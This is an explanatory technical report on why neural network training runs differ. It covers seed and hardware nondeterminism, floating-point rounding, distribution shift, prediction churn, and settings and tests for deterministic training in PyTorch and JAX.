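# Predicting robustness failures in deep neural networks from data shift and training configuration

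## Identical training runs, shifted data and what counts as a failure

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. Engineers use them to find tumours in scans, sort waste and forecast electricity prices. A robustness failure occurs when a network that scored well in testing becomes less accurate, or gives different answers in individual cases, after someone retrains it with the same settings or the data it works on change. Predicting these failures means estimating, before release, how likely they are and how bad they could be. Much of the research concerns classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog".

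### How training sets the weights

Training a classifier requires labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct classes. The network's weights start as random numbers. For each input, the network computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss is a single number that measures how far the scores are from the correct label. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Together these slopes form the gradient. Training moves each weight a little in the direction opposite its slope and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. Boston University's *Neural Networks I* lecture notes compare this to getting down a mountain in fog by finding the steepest way down, taking a few steps and looking again.

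The notes work through one training step by hand, using a network with four adjustable numbers and a single example whose correct output is 0. The network outputs a number instead of a class, which keeps the arithmetic short. It first outputs −2, so the loss, half the squared error, is 2. One weight is 1, and the slope of the loss with respect to it is 4. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.05, the weight's new value is 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8. Updating the other three numbers in the same way brings the output to −0.935 and the loss to 0.437.

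Real training sets are too large to go through before every step, so training computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, takes a step, and repeats with the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. After training, the developer uses accuracy on a test set, labelled examples kept out of training, to estimate accuracy on future inputs. This estimate depends on future inputs coming from the same source as the test set. It also applies to only one trained model, and a second run would have produced a different model.

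### One run as one draw

The loss of a neural network has many low points, so where the descent ends depends on the starting weights and the order of the batches, both of which are random. A random seed, the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, fixes both for a given run. The training configuration is everything else that defines the run, except the data: the architecture (how the network's layers fit together), the optimiser (the rule for taking steps), the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the software libraries and the hardware. Identical training runs share their data and training configuration, but their seeds may differ.

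*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) treats each training run as a random draw from a probability distribution over possible models, which the training procedure defines. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

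These figures come from one stable setup that was trained for long enough. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each (18,600 runs) on image classifiers and on networks that forecast time series such as traffic and weather. For ResNet20, a small image network, the gap between the best and worst runs on CIFAR-10 was 11.04 points after 10 epochs and 1.18 points after 200, a difference that a single accuracy figure from each experiment would not reveal.

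### Causes in the data and causes in the training configuration

*A Tale of Two Cities* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) sorts the causes of failure into data and configuration. This distinction is helpful because the two require different checks.

Three kinds of problems come from the data. Weak labels are training labels that are partly wrong, incomplete or produced by a rough rule, such as a script that marks every email from an unknown sender as spam. In a small sample, each example has a lot of influence on the model, so a different sample of the same size would have produced a noticeably different model. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on.

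Much of the randomness in a training configuration is deliberate. Training starts from random weights, shuffles the batches and often crops or flips images at random. Many networks also contain random layers, the best known being dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at each training step. Coakley and Gundersen, following earlier work, call these algorithmic sources. Their other category, implementation sources, comes from the hardware and software used to run the training. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and a parallel processor may not always use the same order. Some libraries also choose automatically among several routines for the same calculation. Setting the seed controls the algorithmic sources but not the implementation sources.

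In practice, changes in the data and random variation between training runs occur together. Suppose a company retrains its classifier every month on new data, and one month the accuracy falls by one percentage point. The new labels may be worse, the customers may have changed, or random variation in training may have produced a worse model. The company can't tell which of these happened from the accuracy alone.

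### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Write X for the input and Y for the correct label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each input and label occurring together. For Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a distribution shift is any case where the joint distribution in training differs from the one in testing. That covers a lot of ground. A finer division follows from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

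P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the probability of each label given the input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, names each shift according to which factor changes while the factor paired with it stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used to classify cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks like nothing in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

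Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same. During a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but its symptoms are the same as before. A model that learned how common flu was in summer will now diagnose it too rarely.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) over time. If psychiatrists revise the criteria for a disorder, the same patient record can call for a different diagnosis, and a model that used to be right about that record becomes wrong.

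The term "concept drift" is not used consistently. *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on artificial data streams, follows a convention in which it covers both covariate shift ("virtual" drift) and a changed relation between input and label ("real" drift). Here it means only the changed relation. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) point out in *Drift Happens* that the kinds of shift usually occur together. One of their datasets holds 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to predict the sitter's sex. Hairstyles, clothes and accessories changed greatly over that period, so a classifier can do well on held-out portraits from the decades it was trained on and badly on later ones.

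Data shift need not involve time. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, so its test score would have been almost no evidence that it could tell sick older men from healthy ones.

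The same textbook gives a reason to be modest about forecasting. If every cat and dog label is swapped while the images stay the same, a classifier with 95% accuracy drops to 5%. No calculation on the unlabelled images could reveal the change. Any forecast of accuracy on unlabelled data therefore has to assume something about what stayed fixed. That assumption may be reasonable, since labels are seldom swapped like this, but it can be wrong.

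### Four things a forecast can be about

"Will this model fail?" can mean at least four things, and a good answer to one of them may say little about the others.

The most familiar measure is mean accuracy on new data across identical training runs. A developer can calculate it if the target data (the data expected in use) have labels. Before a release, however, developers often have only unlabelled inputs. Yu and colleagues treat this case as a separate problem, performance prediction. Another problem arises when there are no test data at all and developers can study only the properties of the model or its training data.

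Between-run spread is the variation across identical runs, usually given as a standard deviation. Coakley and Gundersen found no statistically reliable relation between mean accuracy and the gap from best run to worst across 28 image-classification experiments, but they found a moderate correlation (about 0.42) across 94 time-series experiments. Spread on a finite test set also overstates the real differences in quality between runs, so Jordan separately estimates the variance over the whole underlying population.

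Tail risk is the chance that a single run turns out far worse than the typical run. The standard deviation obscures it when the distribution is skewed. Coakley and Gundersen count a run as a bad outlier if it lies beyond the worse quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. Time-series networks averaged 2.83 bad outliers per hundred runs, and image classifiers trained from random weights averaged 1.0. Because this measure is relative to the spread of the runs, an outlier may be only a fraction of an accuracy point worse when the runs lie close together. A release decision therefore also needs a limit in accuracy points, as well as enough runs. Most studies use between three and ten, but if one run in a hundred collapses, a set of ten will miss the problem about 90% of the time.

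The last target is a change in individual predictions without a change in accuracy. It is measured by the disagreement rate, often called churn, which is the share of inputs on which two trained models predict different classes. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%. If the better model is right wherever the other is and also corrects some of its errors, they disagree on 1% of inputs. If their errors never overlap, they disagree on 19%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. Accuracy alone does not determine how far below that limit it falls.

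In Jordan's 60,000 runs, overall accuracy barely changed from run to run, but the label given to a single image could depend largely on the seed. One test photograph got the right label in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%.

In chemistry, the effect can determine which molecules a laboratory makes. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained classifiers on nine benchmarks, each time on a new random resample of the same training set. Between two retrainings, accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, while the predicted class changed for 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. Both the data and the seed varied between runs, so the figures combine small-sample effects with training randomness. Both also affect a laboratory that updates its data and retrains.

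The invented numbers below show how the four can differ. Each row is a training configuration run 1,000 times, and the column headings give the limits a release team has set.

| Configuration | Mean accuracy on new data (at least 90%) | Between-run spread (at most 1.0 point) | Runs 10 or more points below the median (at most 1 in 1,000) | Disagreement rate (at most 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86%, fails | 0.3 | 0 | 6% |
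| B | 92% | 1.5, fails | 0 | 7% |
| C | 92% | 0.7 | 5, fails | 6% |
| D | 92% | 0.2 | 0 | 12%, fails |

Configuration A can occur when a shift affects every run alike, so that the runs agree with one another and are often wrong together. In configuration C, five runs out of a thousand each drop by ten points, which adds so little to the standard deviation across all the runs that it stays well within the limit. Configuration D would pass any check that looks only at accuracy.

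How much each column matters depends on the use. A team that trains once and ships the result can catch a collapsed run with a labelled test set, provided the collapse shows up on data like the training set. A team that retrains every month faces disagreement between successive models every month, and some customers or patients get a different answer that nobody can explain to them.

### Robustness without an attacker

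Robustness here means stable performance under changes of data and of training configuration. Coakley and Gundersen use the word more narrowly, for low variation under algorithmic and implementation noise, and Zhang and colleagues use it for consistent performance on new and future data. A large neighbouring field uses it to mean resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to force a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues include such attacks among their factors. Yu and colleagues list them separately from distribution shift, which seems better for forecasting because an attacker searches for the inputs on which a particular model does worst. A new seed or a change of season involves no such search, so a forecast of ordinary performance gives no assurance against attack.

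Someone who has to judge a model before release would naturally start by controlling the randomness in the software, because otherwise comparisons between two runs mean little, and by learning how a difference the size of a rounding error can grow into a different model. They can then repeat the training run to measure the spread in results. With that spread as a baseline, they can measure how much weak labels, small samples and shifted data add to it, and forecast accuracy on unlabelled target data from the model's confidence or from the disagreement between runs. Next, they can search for the combinations of data and configuration that do the most damage, and finally decide whether to reduce the spread, release the model or hold it back.

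## Sources of randomness in training software and how to remove them

Making two training runs produce the same model requires finding every source of randomness. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian et al., 2020) lists seven. The four algorithmic sources are initial weights, batch order, data augmentation and random layers. The three implementation sources are parallel data loading, automatic choice of GPU routines and unordered parallel addition, all side effects of making the calculation fast.

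### What a random seed controls

If all the units in a layer started with the same weights, they would compute the same output, receive the same gradient and remain copies of one another. Random initial weights prevent this, but they can also make training fail. Pham and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, 16 times with default settings. The best run reached 99.0% accuracy, while four runs ended between 8.6% and 19.7%. Guessing would give about 10%. The researchers attribute the failures to the initial weights. When they fixed the seeds, the widest accuracy gap between LeNet5 runs was 1.2 points. Fixing a seed does not prevent failure, however, because a seed that makes training collapse will do so every time.

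Batch order matters because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous step. Most programs reshuffle the examples every epoch so that the network does not adapt to a long stretch of one class. Augmentation randomly crops and flips images to give the network more variety than the dataset contains.

All four algorithmic sources take their numbers from pseudo-random generators, and one program often contains several. Python, the numerical library NumPy and the training library PyTorch each have their own. NumPy programs can also create separate generator objects, which the global NumPy seed does not affect. If a developer forgets to seed one generator, the augmentation may vary between runs while everything else repeats.

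### What remains when every seed is fixed

A graphics processing unit (GPU) does most of the arithmetic in training, while separate processes load and prepare the examples. If the program accepts examples in the order these processes finish, one slow disk read can change the batch order, even though the seed fixed the shuffle.

GPU libraries usually contain several routines for the same operation. With autotuning on, the software times these routines and keeps the fastest. OpenXLA, which develops the compiler used by JAX (another training library), notes that this choice depends on differences of microseconds. A warmer chip or a busier machine can therefore change which routine is chosen. The routines compute the same mathematical function, but they split up the work differently and so add numbers in a different order.

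The order matters because of rounding. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. The result of a short sum then depends on where the brackets go:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. The differences are usually small. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) repeated a parallel sum of 64-bit numbers ten times, and the results agreed to fifteen digits.

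A GPU adds a long list of numbers quickly by dividing it among thousands of threads, which are small streams of instructions that run at the same time. The simplest way to combine their results is atomic addition. Each thread adds its number to a shared total, and the hardware processes these additions one at a time so that none are lost. The hardware does not guarantee their order, which changes with thread timing from run to run, so the rounding changes too.

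Training involves many such sums because the slope for each weight combines contributions from every example in the batch. *DASH* (2026) measured the effect in attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. Over ten identical gradient calculations, the largest deviation averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ or 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, depending on which positions could use information from which others. The deviation was zero when the order of addition was fixed.

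One way to fix the order of addition is to add numbers in pairs. For a list of n numbers, the first thread adds the 1st number to the (n/2 + 1)th, the second adds the 2nd to the (n/2 + 2)th, and so on. This halves the list, and the threads repeat the process until one number is left. Every number has the same partner in every run. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that this took 0.2% longer than the fastest unordered method on one NVIDIA GPU and 7.8% longer on a newer one. On an AMD GPU, a method with a fixed order was the fastest.

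Other operations are harder to run in a fixed order. The PyTorch operation index_add adds values to positions given in a separate list, and several values may go to the same position. On an NVIDIA H100, the deterministic version took 161 microseconds and the ordinary one took 12.8. OpenXLA attributes similar slowdowns in its own software to the extra pass that deterministic versions may need to sort the values by destination.

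### Fixed-seed runs in practice

Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested the effect of a single unordered addition operation, index_add. They trained a graph neural network, a type of network for data with links between items, to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects using the papers' words and citations. The only source of randomness was index_add. After ten epochs, 1,000 runs had produced 1,000 different sets of weights, although the losses were similar. Unordered addition alone can therefore prevent researchers from recovering the exact same model, even when all runs perform about equally well.

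Pham and colleagues had earlier measured the effect on accuracy, with 16 runs in each setting. They used TensorFlow 1.14 and other 2020-era software, so the exact numbers are out of date. In the best-known case, they trained WideResNet-28-10, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With all seeds fixed on the same GPU model, accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. This 2.9-point gap was the largest among 11 combinations of library versions, and the smallest was 1.6 points. The experiment did not separate the effects of data loading, autotuning and atomic addition, so it can't show how much of the gap came from rounding alone.

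In the same set of runs, accuracy on the class "camel" was 38.1% in one run and 90.5% in another. Pham and colleagues had set aside most of the usual test images for choosing between versions of each model, which left 2,500 for the final test. Only 21 of those were camels, so the two percentages represent 8 and 19 correct answers.

The two models differed on at least 11 of the 21 camel photographs, but the experiment doesn't establish that their accuracy on camels in general differed by anything like 52 points. Pham and colleagues argue that a shortage of images doesn't explain the gap because the other classes have similar numbers. That shows only that camels were not unusually rare, and about 25 images per class is very few. Suppose every camel image had a 65% chance of a correct label in each run, independently of the others. Accuracy on 21 images would then have a standard deviation of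 about 10 points, and the best and worst of 16 runs would differ by about 37 points on average. The camel gap is also the largest among 100 classes. Test-set noise affects the overall 2.9-point gap too.

### Hardware and subgroups

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), separated algorithmic from implementation noise by controlling one and letting the other vary. In ten runs of ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-100, implementation noise alone gave accuracy a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.28 points, depending on the GPU, compared with 0.7 for WideResNet in the earlier study. Individual predictions varied more than accuracy did. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, pairs of runs with the same seed disagreed on an average of 14.68% of test images. Algorithmic noise alone gave 14.89%, and the next section explains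 why the two are so close.

Among the GPUs, the V100 produced the most disagreement from implementation noise. It also had the most arithmetic units, so Zhuang and colleagues suggest that more parallel work creates more variation. Google's TPU, a chip that executes its operations in a fixed order, had no implementation noise when the seeds were fixed, but it was still sensitive to the order of the data. When the researchers put all 50,000 training images into one batch on the TPU and changed only their order within it, the trained models made different predictions, even though the gradient is the same sum and would not change in exact arithmetic.

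Zhuang and colleagues also report that noise affects small groups most. They trained ResNet-18 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to detect an attribute that few of the men had. The standard deviation of the false-negative rate (the share of people with the attribute whom the model misses) was up to 4.6 times as high for men as it was overall. The standard deviation of accuracy was up to 3.3 times as high for older people as it was overall.

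Part of this follows from the size of the groups. Men made up 1,387 of the 24,267 training portraits with the attribute, or about one in 17.5. If the test set had similar proportions and each prediction varied independently, the small number of men would raise the standard deviation by a factor of about 4.2, the square root of 17.5. The same calculation gives about 2.1 for older people, so more of the reported 3.3 remains unexplained. These ratios are therefore weak evidence that individual predictions were less stable for men than for women. A hospital or lender should still care about an error rate that changes with each retraining, whatever the reason.

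### Settings for a deterministic run

The switches below come mainly from PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) and from OpenXLA. JAX programs pass the compiler options through the environment variable `XLA_FLAGS`.

| Source of randomness | PyTorch | JAX on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, batch order, augmentation, random layers | `torch.manual_seed(0)`, `random.seed(0)`, `np.random.seed(0)` | A fixed starting key for JAX's random functions, plus the Python and NumPy seeds |
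| Parallel data loading | A seeded `generator` and a `worker_init_fn` that seeds each loading process | The seed and ordering options of the data library |
| Autotuning | `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` | `--xla_gpu_autotune_level=0`, or saved choices from an earlier run |
| Unordered addition | `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | `--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops` |

For matrix multiplication on NVIDIA GPUs, an older PyTorch page also requires the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG`. The May 2026 page omits it, but the recipe in NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* sets it to `:4096:8`, so keeping it is the cautious choice.

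In PyTorch, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` selects a deterministic routine where one exists and otherwise stops the program with an error. Setting `warn_only=True` replaces the error with a warning, but the fast attention routines still add numbers in an order that can vary between runs. The error is more useful because it identifies the operation that needs replacing.

PyTorch's documentation on determinism is not fully reliable. The page for *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists index_add on a GPU as deterministic when that setting is on, but the Reproducibility page shows a form of the same operation failing with an error. Shanmugavelu and colleagues encountered a similar contradiction with another operation in 2024.

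Attention routines can make results vary between runs. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that a language model run twice on NVIDIA GH200 hardware gave bit-identical results at only 30% of text positions, and that PyTorch's deterministic mode did not fix this. The cause was an attention routine in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks, and disabling it made all positions match. According to PyTorch, deterministic mode already disables this routine. Given this discrepancy, it is safer to choose the attention routine explicitly and test the result.

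### What determinism costs and where it stops

Zhuang and colleagues measured GPU time in deterministic mode as a percentage of the default time. On a V100, it ranged from 101% for MobileNet, a network designed for phones, to 185% for VGG-19, an older and heavier one. Their largest figure was 746%, on the older P100, for a test network with large image filters. They call this an overhead of 746%, but their plot sets the default at 100%, so the network took about 7.5 times as long.

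Recent estimates for whole training programs are lower. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) cites a 20–30% slowdown from PyTorch's global determinism switch. Its experiments avoided most of that by rewriting the one nondeterministic operation, which slowed training by about 1%. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide to verl's software for training language models with reinforcement learning, reports a typical throughput loss of 10–30%, and more if a second model scores the answers.

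The slowdown from deterministic training is also shrinking as engineers write better routines. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the deterministic modes of two widely used attention routines, FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, take 24% and 19% longer than their default modes. With its own routine, the time per training step for a language model with a billion weights was within 0.5% of the time with the unordered versions. Three runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights.

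No setting guarantees the same result on different hardware or with different software. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across its own releases, across platforms, or between a GPU and a CPU. For training on multiple GPUs, AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* generally requires the same number of GPUs, the same division of work among them, and the same library versions. Splitting a batch across eight GPUs instead of four changes the partial sums, even if each GPU adds its own share in a fixed order.

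The switches also don't always control custom code. AMD found two such cases in the routines written for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, and both made the gradient calculation unrepeatable. The configuration that produced identical results across runs fits in memory only for short texts, so AMD treats it as a correctness check and does not recommend it for real training.

Both AMD and verl advise using determinism for debugging and tests and turning it off for production training. It is most useful when a developer wants to change one thing and be sure that nothing else caused the difference. Determinism doesn't show how much results vary between seeds, so a team that wants to measure that variation should train with different seeds, and can leave the fast nondeterministic routines on.

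### Checking the weights bit by bit

The reliable way to check whether two training runs match is to compare their weights, because runs with similar accuracy can still differ, as the graph-network experiment showed. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* does this with a hash, a short code computed from all the bits of the weights. The weights are almost certainly identical if the hashes match, and certainly different if they don't.

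A sensible test is to run the program twice in separate processes and hash the weights before training, after the first step, after a hundred steps and at the end. If the hashes differ before training, that points to the initial weights. If they first differ after a step, that points to the data, a random layer or an unordered routine. A third run with a different seed should change the hash, which confirms that the comparison works. The test should use the real model and batch size, because a small trial can pass where the full run would fail. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that variation shows up more readily in larger arrays.

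A mismatch can also come from faulty hardware. Because of rounding, a chip that meets its specification can give different answers when it adds the same numbers in a different order. A defective chip gives a wrong answer even when the calculation and its order are unchanged. The size of the mismatch is not enough to distinguish a defect from rounding, since a flipped bit may change a number enormously or only in its last digit.

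Determinism makes it easier to distinguish hardware faults from software causes, because it removes the ordinary differences between runs that could hide a small fault. The developer can repeat the same steps on several machines with the same GPU model and software. If one machine's results repeatedly differ from the others', its hardware is probably faulty. If results vary on every machine, the cause is more likely an unordered routine that the determinism settings don't cover, or a bug such as reading memory that the program never filled. In deterministic mode, PyTorch fills such memory with a known value by default.

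### Language models that vary without retraining

A language model generates text by scoring each possible next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero it always takes the highest-scoring token, which removes deliberate randomness. Its answers can still vary, according to *Deterministic Inference*, from the documentation of SGLang, a program for running such models.

A language model server can return different outputs for the same prompt because its batch size changes. The server combines requests from many users, and the number of requests varies from moment to moment. A different batch size can make the library split its sums differently, which changes the rounding. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this change can reverse their order, and every later token then follows from a different text. Unordered addition within a routine is often not the cause. *The Token Not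 Taken* (2026) recounts an analysis by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, who found that many routines return the same result whenever the batch is the same.

Low precision makes this more likely. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight binary digits of precision. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis*, two ways of running the same model that are equivalent in exact arithmetic produced the same output in only 20 of 32 cases. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared different batch sizes, GPU types and numbers of GPUs, and found that 32-bit arithmetic removed most of the variation.

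Another remedy is a batch-invariant routine, which gives each request the same result whatever else is in the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first version from Thinking Machines Lab gave identical answers in 1,000 repeated runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and the SGLang team later cut the overhead to about 34%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 20% for Thinking Machines Lab's routines on matrix multiplication alone. The results of these routines still depend on the type of GPU. That paper's system, ReproFuse, is designed to produce identical bits across GPU types by using only arithmetic operations that follow a common standard.

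A tester who compares two language models has to keep each model's weights fixed and run both under the same serving conditions. Otherwise the same model can get a different score because the server was busier during one test.

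## How a tiny numerical difference produces a different model

Rounding errors seldom matter in a single long sum, because some are upward and others downward, and most cancel. They may not cancel in training, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If rounding changes one weight slightly, the network computes slightly different scores at the next step, and therefore a slightly different gradient, which changes many other weights. The difference then shrinks or grows depending on the learning rate and the shape of the loss.

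### When a small difference grows

Take a network with a single weight w and a loss of ½hw². The number h is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends. The slope is hw, so one step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηh)w. If two copies of the network start a distance d apart, then after n steps the distance between them is

|1 − ηh|ⁿ × d

Suppose η is 0.1. With h = 5, each step halves the difference, so less than a thousandth of it is left after ten steps. With h = 25, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands further up the other side. The difference grows by 50% at every step, so 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ becomes about 0.006 after 40 steps. A difference also grows where the loss curves downwards, such as near the top of a hill, because h is negative there and the factor is above 1.

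If a real network had the same excessive curvature everywhere, training would diverge. *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis* (Sun, Lao and colleagues, 2022) argues that networks exceed the limit only in some places and only temporarily. As the weights swing outwards, they reach regions where the loss curves less, and the swings stop growing, which the paper calls a restrained instability. Training still succeeds, but the swings have already amplified the rounding errors. The proofs cover simplified image networks, so the argument for full-sized networks relies on experiments.

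In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues multiplied the gradient by an odd number k and divided the learning rate by k. This changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it can change the last binary digit of a step. They trained ResNet-56, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with six values of k for each of six batch orders, and fixed everything else. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 0.16 points when only k changed and 0.17 when only the batch order changed, although changing the batch order disturbed the gradient about 200 million times as much. Each standard deviation comes from only six runs, so the close match is partly luck. Even so, the final spread clearly isn't proportional to the size of the initial disturbance.

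One possible cause was ReLU, a function in many networks that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a rounding error there could switch the slope from one value to the other. The researchers replaced ReLU with a smooth function and still got a standard deviation of 0.15 points. They also report similar results with 64-bit arithmetic, so higher precision did not solve the problem. With a low enough learning rate, the difference between the two copies shrank instead of growing, as the formula above predicts, but training at such low rates can be very slow.

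### One bit in one weight

A year earlier, Summers and Dinneen (2021) had compared the sources of randomness directly in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They gave each source its own seed and varied one source at a time over 100 runs, holding the others constant. The GPU library cuDNN has no seed, so they switched its nondeterministic routines on for one set of runs and off for the others. They trained ResNet-14, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs to an accuracy of about 90%.

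They then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They controlled every source of randomness and, in each run, moved one randomly chosen initial weight to the next number that the 32-bit format can represent.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Batch order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
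| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN routines | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The standard deviations are uncertain by 0.01 to 0.02 points, so the rows are hard to tell apart. Changing one bit in one weight had almost the same effect as using a new set of initial weights.

In one pair of runs, the changed weight went from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, they were 90.0% and 90.12%. Pairs of networks from this kind of experiment still disagreed on about one test image in ten, so close final accuracies don't show that the effect of the change disappeared.

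The instability needs at least one hidden layer, a layer between the input and the output. Summers and Dinneen repeated the one-bit test on a linear model, which has no hidden layers and whose loss has no separate valleys, and no test predictions changed. With one fully connected hidden layer, the standard deviation of accuracy rose to 0.28 points.

The result also held for a small language model and for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where the one-bit change produced 20.6% disagreement and all sources together produced 20.7%. It was weaker on handwritten digits, an easy task on which the baseline network scored 99.14%. There the one-bit change produced 0.30% disagreement and all sources together produced 0.56%.

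### Why removing one source barely helps

If the four sources in the table made independent contributions, their variances would add up. The standard deviation with all four switched on would then be

√(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.47 points

The measured value was 0.26. Any one source of noise makes the runs differ about as much as all the sources combined. This is why Zhuang and colleagues found almost as much disagreement from implementation noise as from algorithmic noise.

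Fixing every seed therefore achieves very little if cuDNN's nondeterministic routines are left on. In the table, it would reduce the standard deviation from 0.26 to 0.22 points and the disagreement from 10.7% to 10.5%. A team that only wants to measure the typical spread can vary whichever source of randomness is most convenient.

Some sources of variation may be more likely than others to make a training run collapse, but standard deviations from a setup that trains reliably can't show whether they are. Pham and colleagues attributed the LeNet5 runs that ended near chance accuracy to their initial weights, so a team looking for collapsed runs should vary the initial weights as well.

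### Perturbing a copy partway through training

The one-bit experiment disturbs the network before training starts. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked how the result depends on when the disturbance comes. Their spawn-and-perturb experiment has five steps:

1. Choose the starting weights, either random or from a network that has already learned another task.
2. Train the network for t steps.
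3. Copy it and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same augmentation and deterministic routines.
5. Measure how far apart the two finished networks are.

Without a perturbation, the two copies finished exactly identical, which confirms that nothing else was driving them apart.

The main measure was the loss barrier. Two networks of the same shape can be blended by averaging their weights, with a share α from one and 1 − α from the other. If the finished weights are θ and θ′ and L is the training loss, the barrier is the largest value, over all shares α between 0 and 1, of

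L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

Suppose both copies have a loss of 0.1 and the worst blend, halfway between them, has a loss of 1.5. The barrier is then 1.4, and the copies lie in separate valleys. If the barrier is zero, the loss along the straight path between the copies never rises above the level expected from the losses at its ends. Kwok and colleagues take this to mean that both copies lie in the same valley.

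A high barrier could appear between two networks that behave identically, because reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the outputs. The researchers tried to undo any such reordering before measuring the barriers, but the barriers did not fall. A better method of matching the units might still lower the barriers, but the researchers think this is unlikely.

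The effect of a perturbation depended heavily on when it was applied. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a barrier. Perturbations of the same size had much less effect after about 125 steps, or 0.5% of training. Beyond the halfway point, only perturbations about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced a barrier.

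Lengthening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from a low value to its peak, made the network more stable. So did making the network wider, with fewer layers and a similar number of weights. Combining the two changes lowered the barriers further, but a perturbation at the very start of training still produced a barrier. The paper's main text reports that larger batches improve stability and that weight decay (a setting that pulls all weights towards zero) reduces it. Its appendix reports the reverse, so neither claim can be relied on without a new test.

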